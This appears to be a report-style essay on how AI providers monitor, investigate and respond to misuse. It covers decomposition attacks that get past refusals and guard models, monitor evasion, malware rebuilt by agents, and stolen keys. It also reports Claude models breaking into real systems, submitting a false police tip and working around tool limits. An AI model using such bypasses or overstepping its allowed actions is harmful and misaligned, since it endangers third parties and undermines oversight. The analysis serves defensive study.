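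The remaining questions were multiple-choice, so a guesser would get some right. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly because its refusal training led it to refuse nearly all of them. When an attacking program split each question into harmless-looking parts, using at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question, accuracy rose to 50.6%.

A guard model that judged each of these parts alone did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76. The researchers then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and has a language model judge them together. They tested it on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. With the trained guard as judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the extra context was most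 useful to a model that could reason about it.

An AUC of 0.86 is still too low for automatic bans. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), and recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*f*) + *d*),

where *f* is the false-positive rate. An AUC of 0.86 gives *d* ≈ 1.53. The monitor would catch about 60% of harmful users if it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, 21% if it flagged 1%, and 6% if it flagged 0.1%. Real scores need not follow such curves. The test was also unusually hard, because its harmless users asked about hazardous biology too, and most people on a real service would be easier to tell from an attacker.

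However, the study also found that false alarms rose sharply for every classifier tested as harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's traffic. This is the base-rate problem again, within one user's history. The provider must also be able to trace requests to one person, which Brown and colleagues assume it can do. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider cannot tell from records of requests alone whether accounts with no visible connection are pooling their answers.

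### Checking who is asking

A provider can get better evidence of its users' identities by asking for it. Checking everyone would be costly and intrusive, so Anthropic and OpenAI focus these checks on security professionals who apply for their vetted-access programs.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires organisations to prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain controls in place. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of the three tiers, Defense Access, and need a paid plan. Anthropic reviews every applicant for the highest tier in collaboration with the US government. Members must normally accept data retention so that the company can watch for misuse. Vetting thus gives the provider a name, a stated purpose to compare with later requests, and a record of those requests. Members also have something to lose, because Anthropic can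 narrow or withdraw their access.

OpenAI's equivalent is part of its Daybreak security products. Individuals can apply for the first level, Daybreak Blue, but normally only approved organisations can get the second, Daybreak Red, which reduces refusals on the newest models. OpenAI checks the identity of individual applicants and has requirements for hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in. It forbids members to resell access or build it into products for customers, which would let people OpenAI hasn't vetted use a member's access.

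These conditions exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that a government could compel it to share access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A competent defender can therefore be refused because of where they work. Independent researchers are limited to the lower levels. Some people also need anonymity. Someone investigating a government's spyware, for instance, may have good reason not to give a company their name and a record of their work. They can still use the standard models, which refuse more requests, or an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

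### Use that the provider cannot see

Open-weight models are, in principle, the largest gap in monitoring. Stein and colleagues point out that if someone runs such a model on rented servers, the cloud company still handles the data and could monitor it. If people run it on their own hardware, including a laptop or phone, there is no central host. The developer cannot keep logs, close accounts or reliably withdraw copies already downloaded. For these models, the developer has to rely almost entirely on what it does before release to prevent misuse.

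Zero data retention, which some customers have, leaves a smaller and more deliberate gap. Automatic classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but the provider has no stored text to compare across days. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. After written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep that customer's flagged content and have people review it.

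Anthropic relaxed its retention rule within months. It is letting eligible businesses use the Fable models for internal work with zero retention until its system for storing records in the customer's cloud is ready. The company had argued that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires stored data, so it has accepted that it will temporarily be less able to detect misuse by these customers, whom it presumably regards as lower risk.

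A person can also divide a project between providers, so that each sees only part of it. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio may miss misuse spread over several models. The attackers in the benchmark by Brown and colleagues did part of their work on a weaker open-weight model, where no provider could observe it. Providers could share information about suspicious users, but this would include people who had done nothing wrong. Even a complete set of conversations would not show what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone sent the emails that an assistant wrote.

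### The case against keeping records

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, marriages, debts and political views. To catch misuse across requests, a provider has to store what everyone says, and on the imagined service it would keep 100,000 conversations for each one involving serious misuse. Thieves can steal these records, courts can demand them, and a new owner or government can use them for purposes the original policy ruled out. Some people will avoid asking about an abortion or a protest because they suspect someone might read the question, and an audit of the provider's conduct would not detect this.

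The political danger is greater. Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn in *Safe beyond sale* that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. They compare the extreme case to proposals for scanning WhatsApp messages on people's phones. A tool that groups conversations by meaning, such as Clio, can be used on any subject. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, ran Clio on them and removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning tasks such as writing campaign material. Anthropic was enforcing a published rule, but a government could use the same steps to find its critics.

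Providers reply that they limit who reads the data and delete it on schedule. These measures offer real protection, but they depend largely on providers keeping their promises, and both companies make exceptions where the law requires them to keep data. Access logs discourage employees from snooping but don't protect the data from a valid court order. Deletion is the stronger protection, because once a conversation is deleted, nobody can steal it or force the provider to hand it over.

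Summaries offer another kind of privacy protection. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final output when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations, and outside auditors in the 2026 pilot could not identify any users. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that it can still leak personal information despite its layers of protection, and they argue that the audit did not rule this out. These results have little bearing on safety investigations, where Anthropic deliberately links Clio's output to accounts.

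A more substantial reply is to let the provider's software search the records while someone else holds them. Anthropic had expected its retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to its risk report, quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Many businesses objected. Banks and law firms told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see their material, and that letting another company hold it means notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic responded by letting them store the records themselves.

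In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer either stores the content or holds the keys to an encrypted copy. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more, for example in an appeal.

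This improves privacy, but it makes unforeseen misuse harder to discover. The alerts can only report harms that fit an existing category. The customer's staff have to recognise any new kind of harm and decide to tell OpenAI, and they see only their own company's traffic. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so it leaves out the people with the least bargaining power.

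Stein and Dunlop mention a different compromise, monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would leave most private conversations unmonitored, but it would also have missed the networks that Clio found, since those used consumer accounts. Limiting long-term records by type of harm seems more promising than limiting them by type of customer. Keeping a month of text is much easier to justify when one missed attack could kill many people than when the offence is search-engine spam. In defending their arrangements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many serious cases it found only because it could compare stored requests. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how much the loss of privacy improves safety.

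## Investigating suspected misuse and deciding what to do

When a flag gives a provider grounds to suspect misuse, someone has to examine the stored conversations, work out what the user was doing and choose a response. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps for this work: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone if the evidence allows, disrupting it, strengthening the safeguards and, when relevant, sharing what was learned with governments, partners and the public.

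### From an alarm to a case

Anthropic's investigators learn of possible misuse from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as well as from monitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic was using Claude to write news for a local radio station. The finished stories mostly read like a local journalist's work, but the user had openly asked Claude for pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. A monitor that read the instructions could have noticed this, although Anthropic found the account through the tip. The company has since built automatic detectors for similar behaviour.

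Investigators use stored records to find out how long an operation has been running. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes people extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, apparently for *distillation*, the use of one model's output to train another. OpenAI traced the earliest activity it could observe to the first week of July. The operation may have started earlier, since investigators can't see activity from before their records begin.

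An AI company can see some operations earlier than anyone else. A social media company usually notices an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see people planning the campaign and choosing its targets. Anthropic can't see how the material is used outside Claude, so its investigators rely on public research and data from other companies to find out.

Learning who is behind an account can change how investigators understand a case. Anthropic found an account that was rewriting political stories for about 70 fake news sites, which supported different political sides at different times. Investigators traced the operation to a French advertising agency and concluded that it was selling influence to whoever paid. An attacker's skill used to help investigators identify them, but Anthropic no longer considers it a reliable clue, because a lone activist and a state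 spy ran similar campaigns with AI's help. A provider can ban an account without knowing who owns it, so it needs to identify the owner mainly to find the same people's other accounts and to decide whom to warn.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Investigators also need a way to decide which cases deserve the most attention. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to catalogue entries, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

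They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

Multiplying the components gives zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if it lacks a necessary ingredient. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases defenders should look at first, so they added their components instead.

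Suppose threat, model contribution and possible impact are each scored from 0 to 10. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces self-spreading malware. The user has no bad intent, so threat scores 0, but the model's contribution scores 9 and the possible impact 6. Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 15 out of 30. Adding keeps the case under review, so the provider can repair the safeguard that failed to stop the model from writing the malware. It also keeps cases in which someone has plainly built malware but investigators have found no victim.

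However, quite different people can get the same score. Someone who scores 5 on each component also totals 15, and that person may well intend harm. An additive score is therefore reasonable for ordering a queue of cases but a poor basis for deciding whom to ban. Guru and colleagues caution that their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the two halves contain similar numbers of accounts, the rise is far too large to be chance. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. Selection could also have contributed, because if investigators learned to document dangerous cases more fully, more of those cases would have entered the sample. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of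 people using AI for attacks is growing, but these percentages can't support that claim because they describe only the mix of accounts that Anthropic caught and documented.

The number of techniques an account used was a weak predictor of its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, which means it accounted for only about 7% of the variation. The user's technical skill was about as weak a predictor, with a correlation of 0.28. What people asked Claude to do was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one computer to another inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

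The highest-risk group in the study, with the maximum score of 100, ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The number of techniques it used did not set it apart. It used 30, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used even more. Guru and colleagues attribute its high risk to *orchestration*: the group had built software around Claude that let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to do next, with little human involvement.

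The catalogue had no entry for this behaviour. All 13,873 observations matched existing entries, so nothing in the analysis showed that one was missing. An analyst who compared only the lists of techniques would have had no reason to single out this group. However, this is only one case, and the group had also broken into government systems in several countries, which would raise its impact score whatever methods it used. The case is better evidence that counting techniques can miss a dangerous user than that orchestration made this group dangerous. Anthropic is developing ways to detect multi-step autonomous activity and is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE.

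### Agents that rebuilt their own tools

Anthropic's September report describes a spying operation whose targets included Ukrainian and European governments. The company links the operation to the Russian state and a group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operators used AI agents to check whether security products could detect their malware. If a product flagged a tool, the agents modified and rebuilt the tool until the product no longer flagged it.

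This undermines signature matching. Suppose a tool works for *D* days before security companies publish a signature for it, and the attackers then need *R* days to replace it. The share of the time in which they have a working tool is

*D*/(*D* + *R*).

If both periods are a week, that share is half. If agents cut the rebuilding time to a tenth of a day, it rises to about 99%, even though defenders work as fast as before. The numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic says AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders.

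Security products, not Anthropic's monitors, made the detections in this case. But the operators used Claude for each rebuild, so their requests passed through Anthropic's service. Repeatedly changing a program until security products stop flagging it is a pattern that may be easier to recognise than any single version of the program. Stateful monitoring is suited to finding such patterns, though it would also flag some professionals hired to test companies' defences.

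### A stolen key used for three weeks

An *API key* is a secret code that a company's software sends with each request so that the AI provider knows which customer to bill. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole several keys during break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, an activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic.

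The thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. While they used the keys, their activity appeared in the provider's records under a legitimate customer's account. Identity checks do not help, because the customer is who it says it is. Stateful monitoring also works less well, because the owner's ordinary requests dilute the suspicious ones. Anomaly detection based on the customer's own past use seems more promising. If a retailer's shopping assistant starts probing other companies' networks, the change is suspicious even if the account has an excellent record.

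The three weeks cover the whole period of use, so the provider may have become suspicious well before they ended. Still, the case shows how much harm can depend on how quickly the provider responds. Banning the account would punish the victim of the theft, so it is better to cancel the key, tell the owner and help the owner find out how the thieves got in. Anthropic contacted victims as well as authorities and other companies in the ShinyHunters cases.

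### What Google and OpenAI see

Google has a wider view of attacks than a company that relies mainly on its own users' conversations. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' AI tools. For the May edition, the group also drew on the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins at victims' organisations. Such investigators can see what an attacker achieved, which is often invisible to the company whose model the attacker used.

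The Google and Anthropic reports overlap on some points. The November edition describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. In September, according to SecurityBrief US, Google described an intrusion in which an attacker entered a victim's cloud account and switched on AI services there, so the victim's account again provided the computing power. In May, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a *zero-day exploit*, a way to attack a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI, and thinks its discovery may have prevented a large attack.

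OpenAI's latest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the centre's local employees appear to have written much of its published work without knowing they were working for Russians.

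A monitor that looked only for propaganda would have missed much of this activity. Yet OpenAI placed the operation in category five of six on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. By contrast, most of the influence content that Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine attention. The harm an operation does may therefore depend little on how heavily it uses AI.

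The companies' findings on autonomy are compatible because OpenAI's October report covers propaganda, while the others mostly cover hacking. Some operators also split their work between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model.

### The limits of company threat reports

These reports count only the misuse that companies catch. If *M* is the number of cases of misuse and *d* is the share that a company detects, the company catches

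*K* = *Md*

cases. If *K* doubles in a year, misuse may have doubled, detection may have become twice as good, or both may have changed. A company knows *K*, but would need a separate estimate of *d* to work out *M*. Nor do the case studies come with a denominator, such as the number of accounts that investigators examined or the total number of users, so readers cannot turn them into rates.

The cases are not a random sample either. Anthropic says those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel. Large operations are also easier to notice because they leave far more evidence than a fraudster who writes five emails a day. In one distillation campaign, which Anthropic attributes to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to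 CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

A company that reports on its own product also has an interest in appearing vigilant, and describing what criminals did with its model can advertise the model's abilities. Outsiders can check some details. Microsoft published its own account of one method the Russian spies used, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the radio operation. This makes the individual cases fairly credible, but the trends are harder to check because only the company holds the records behind them.

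A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may have prevented misuse, or attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

### Warning, restricting and banning

Once investigators have a suspect, they have to decide how much evidence justifies each response. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is correct, *B* the harm that a response prevents if it is correct, and *C* the harm that it does to the user if it is wrong. The response is better than doing nothing when

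*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose that restricting a suspected fraudster's account prevents 10 units of harm if the suspicion is correct and does half a unit of harm to the user if it is wrong. Restriction is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the suspicion is correct, is above about 5%. A ban might prevent 20 units of harm but do 10 units of harm to an innocent user. Compared with restriction, the ban prevents 10 more units of harm if the user is guilty and does 9.5 more if the user is innocent, so it is better only if *p* is above 9.5/19.5, or about 49%.

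In the earlier example of a two-stage monitor, about 30% of the cases that reached a reviewer were real misuse. With the values above, the provider could reasonably restrict all of those accounts immediately, but should ban one only after a reviewer had found more evidence. The values are invented, and a real provider would find them hard to estimate, but the comparison shows why a provider needs several responses of differing severity and should use the milder ones on weaker evidence.

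A warning does little harm to an innocent user and may be enough to stop a careless one, but it also tells a determined fraudster that the provider is watching. Restrictions can be narrower than a general slowdown. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that if a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would answer more cautiously about information that someone could misuse. OpenAI was also working on applying the same limits to users it predicts are under 18, even without such signs. A novelist writing about violence might find the cautious answers irritating but would keep the account.

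A ban stops the use of one account, but the person can open another or go to a different provider, and the company may no longer see what they do next. Leaving the account open could let investigators learn more, but the model could then help with the harm they are investigating. For serious crimes, it would usually be better to close the account and keep the records.

Sharing information with other companies makes it harder for a banned person to start again elsewhere. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as the addresses of servers that attackers control, and descriptions of the attackers' methods. These are useful to other companies and usually reveal little about ordinary customers. Sharing the name of a suspected user is riskier, because one company's mistake could lock someone out of several services.

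### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

Police referrals are for cases where someone may be in physical danger. A referral can prevent far more harm than a ban, but it also risks getting the user searched or arrested. A lawsuit that followed a mass shooting in Canada concerns how OpenAI handled one such decision.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations in which a user described scenarios involving gun violence, and the company banned the account, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. OpenAI later confirmed that its staff had considered telling the police but decided against it, CP24 (2026) reported. Its threshold for telling the police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Republic, and it had not identified credible or imminent planning. The user kept using ChatGPT through other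 accounts.

On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the same person, then 18, killed two family members at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school. The attacker died by suicide. In MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack.

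In the weeks that followed, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker had had a second account. It also told the Canadian government that it would refer the first account to the police "if it were discovered today", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

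British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court on 21 September 2026. The province claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge school shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It also alleges that safety team members recommended calling the police but Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on it.

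Detection worked in June 2025, since OpenAI's systems found the conversations and people reviewed them, but the response had weaknesses. The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT, and the threshold for referring a user to the police required imminent danger. The user killed eight people in an attack more than seven months after the ban, so staff could have applied the threshold correctly and still not have called the police.

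The formula for choosing a response suggests a much lower threshold. If a referral would prevent 1,000 units of harm when the suspicion is correct and cause an innocent person 10 when it is wrong, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. But at that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 referrals could concern people who would never have hurt anyone. Some would be writing fiction, and others would be in distress and might be frightened or harmed by a visit from armed officers. People with violent thoughts might stop talking about them. Police also have limited time, so each extra referral reduces the attention the others get. The right threshold is therefore probably well above 1%, but it should not depend on whether an attack is imminent, so a credible threat to a school should be referred even if the date is months away.

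It is unclear whether a call to the police would have prevented this attack. They had already responded to mental health calls at the home and had at some point seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to keep the guns. Outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was without reading the conversations, which the province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

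OpenAI reports making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Readers would need figures from earlier quarters to tell how much OpenAI's practice has changed, and the outcomes of the referrals to tell how many were justified. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

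Anthropic has also reported users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for either report. A published threshold would help users understand when a private conversation might reach the police, but it would also give someone planning violence an idea of what to leave out. A company might therefore reasonably publish the general test without the details its reviewers look for.

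### Appeals by people wrongly banned

Reviewers will sometimes ban the wrong person, such as a security worker whose job looks like crime or a customer whose key was stolen. A business that loses access to a model its product depends on may have to stop operating. OpenAI lets users appeal, but the six steps on Anthropic's page do not include an appeal. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of their 832 account holders appealed or had their accounts restored.

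The number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 50 users appeal and reviewers restore 15 of their accounts, the provider would calculate an error rate of 1.5%, although the true rate is 5%. If 100 people who did break the rules also appeal, only one appeal in six comes from an innocent user, and a tired reviewer may start to assume that everyone who appeals is lying.

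To contest a ban, people need to know what they are accused of. A security researcher can't respond to "You violated our policy", but an exact list of the suspicious requests would help a criminal avoid detection next time. A provider could name the type of violation and the approximate dates, and let the user submit evidence such as a contract for security testing. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, with access to the relevant conversations. The provider therefore needs to keep those conversations until the appeal period ends, even if it deletes others sooner.

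Each successful appeal also gives the provider a confirmed false alarm that it can use to retrain its monitors. A police referral is much harder to reverse, because restoring an account does not undo a search or an arrest. A second reviewer should check each referral before the provider sends it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

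## Responding to failures and bypasses nobody foresaw

An investigation usually begins with a rule that a user may have broken, but sometimes no rule, test or monitor covers what has happened. A *zero-day failure* is a flaw or bypass that a system's makers first learn of when it is already occurring or someone is exploiting it. The name comes from computer security, where it means that the makers have had zero days to prepare a repair. They can still prepare a procedure for the necessary steps: learning of the failure, confirming it, containing it, searching old records for earlier cases, repairing the system and testing whether the repair also stops variants.

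### From the first report to a tested repair

A provider may learn of a new failure from its monitors, its users, outside testers or the press. Monitors mostly detect the kinds of harm their designers chose. Users complain about what annoys or frightens them, as they did within days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but a user who has found a profitable bypass has a strong reason not to report it. A *bounty*, a payment for reporting a flaw, gives some of these users a reason to come forward, but it also steers them towards the flaws the programme pays for. Anthropic's bounty of up to $15,000 was for universal bypasses on weapons questions, so a report of a new kind of romance fraud would not have earned it.

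Outside researchers also look for flaws without payment, but their tests can look like attacks. A researcher who expects the provider to close her account may publish the flaw without warning the provider, or say nothing. Providers can make this less likely by promising not to punish good-faith testing and by accepting reports about any kind of harm. A useful flaw report names the model and the date, includes the whole conversation and says how often the failure occurred. If the provider first learns of the failure from a newspaper, people who want to copy the misuse can read about it at the same time.

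Staff have to reproduce a reported failure, which is harder than with ordinary software because a model's answers vary. If a bypass works in 5% of attempts, someone who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might wrongly dismiss the report. By the rule of three, staff need about 60 failed attempts in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

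A provider should start containing a failure or bypass before it can fully explain it. It can block the accounts involved, limit how many requests each account may make, switch off a feature or return to an earlier model. Blocking a few accounts disturbs hardly anyone else, but it does little once the bypass has spread. Switching off a feature also works against misusers the provider hasn't identified, though it interrupts everyone who used the feature properly.

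The first case a provider hears of is often not the first that occurred. Old records can show how long the failure has gone on and who needs a warning, if the search covers the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into another organisation's real systems. The agent missed a set of transcripts, which staff identified in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

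Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that the transcripts contain no others that severe, although a Claude model reviewing Claude's behaviour could miss some of the same problems. A provider that deletes its customers' conversations after 30 days could not have searched back to January.

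A repair can also address the wrong cause. In the four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An obvious repair would be to describe the environment correctly. To test whether the false description explained the behavior, Anthropic edited one transcript to include clearer signs of a real environment. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. Accurate instructions would probably have helped, but this result suggests they would not have been enough.

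### Rapid Response and the multiplication of examples

A common repair for a bypass is to retrain a filter, but staff may have only one or two examples to train it on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to make more. A language model reads one successful bypass, summarises its strategy and writes requests in the same style about other harmful subjects. The researchers call this *proliferation*, and they generated 1,000 such attempts for each strategy. They then trained a classifier on the original bypasses, the generated ones and ordinary requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

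The researchers tested the method on six known strategies and three language models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by an average of 99.6%. The success rate of altered versions of each strategy, which the researchers had prepared but kept out of the training, fell by 93.6%.

Both figures are relative reductions, so a bypass that used to work half the time would now work 0.2% of the time in its known form and 3.2% of the time as a variant. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 18% for the known form and 96% for the variant. So a person who can alter the bypass and keep trying will probably get through, unless the provider notices the failed attempts.

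Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the observed bypasses alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across known and altered forms. With the full set of generated examples, the rate was about 1.3%. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns that match a bypass, like the signatures in an intrusion detection system. These patterns worked well against known attacks but lost much more of their effect against variants, the weakness NIST described in 2001.

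The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues note that this may be partly because the harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test requests. The increase could be larger on a real service, where users ask about other things.

The experiment begins when the provider already has an example, so it assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. This is often false for a kind of harm that nobody has named. The speed of the repair also matters more for some harms than others. A repair on the third day prevents most of the damage when a fraudster needs hundreds of answers over several weeks, but it comes too late if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that attackers who know how the system adapts may design bypasses to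 exploit that process.

Some bypasses require a redesigned safeguard rather than more training examples. Anthropic moved to its exchange classifier because an earlier filter judged answers without seeing the questions, a flaw that further training could hardly have fixed. Developers may also have to repeat repairs, as OpenAI did after each round of outside testing on GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for agents that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can stop an escape method nobody has seen before, as long as the attempt is recognisable as an escape.

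### Claude's actions on real websites

After the break-ins, Anthropic widened its search to less severe cases and to tests that had nothing to do with security. It published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls "persistence". These were malfunctions, because no user was trying to misuse the model, but as with misuse, Anthropic had to find behavior it had not expected.

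Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), describes the four kinds of action with an example of each.

| What Claude did | Example | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Ran a calculation on a university's server | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Sent the police an invented tip about a murder | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model |
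| Reached data behind a token or fee | Used an access token it found on a local government's map site | Mythos 5 |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-reading tool | Shortened addresses that were too long for the tool | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others |

Claude did these things during ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, so an investigation limited to security tests would have missed them. The October cases show that a milder form of the misaligned behaviour in the break-ins did arise in ordinary use. They don't refute Anthropic's September judgment that the behaviour in the break-ins was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, since the company considers the October cases significantly less severe.

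On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that takes information about unsolved killings. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was on that site. In the site's form, Claude indicated that it might know something about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The site had never forwarded it to them.

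Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, as *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) confirms. That was 81 days after its AI model submitted the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that Anthropic had not told them for months.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. This seems fair for the tip, but the police site limited the impact by marking the tip as spam, after Anthropic's own safeguards had let the model submit the form. The spam marking also hid the tip from the people most likely to object to it, so a provider that waited for complaints would never have heard of this case.

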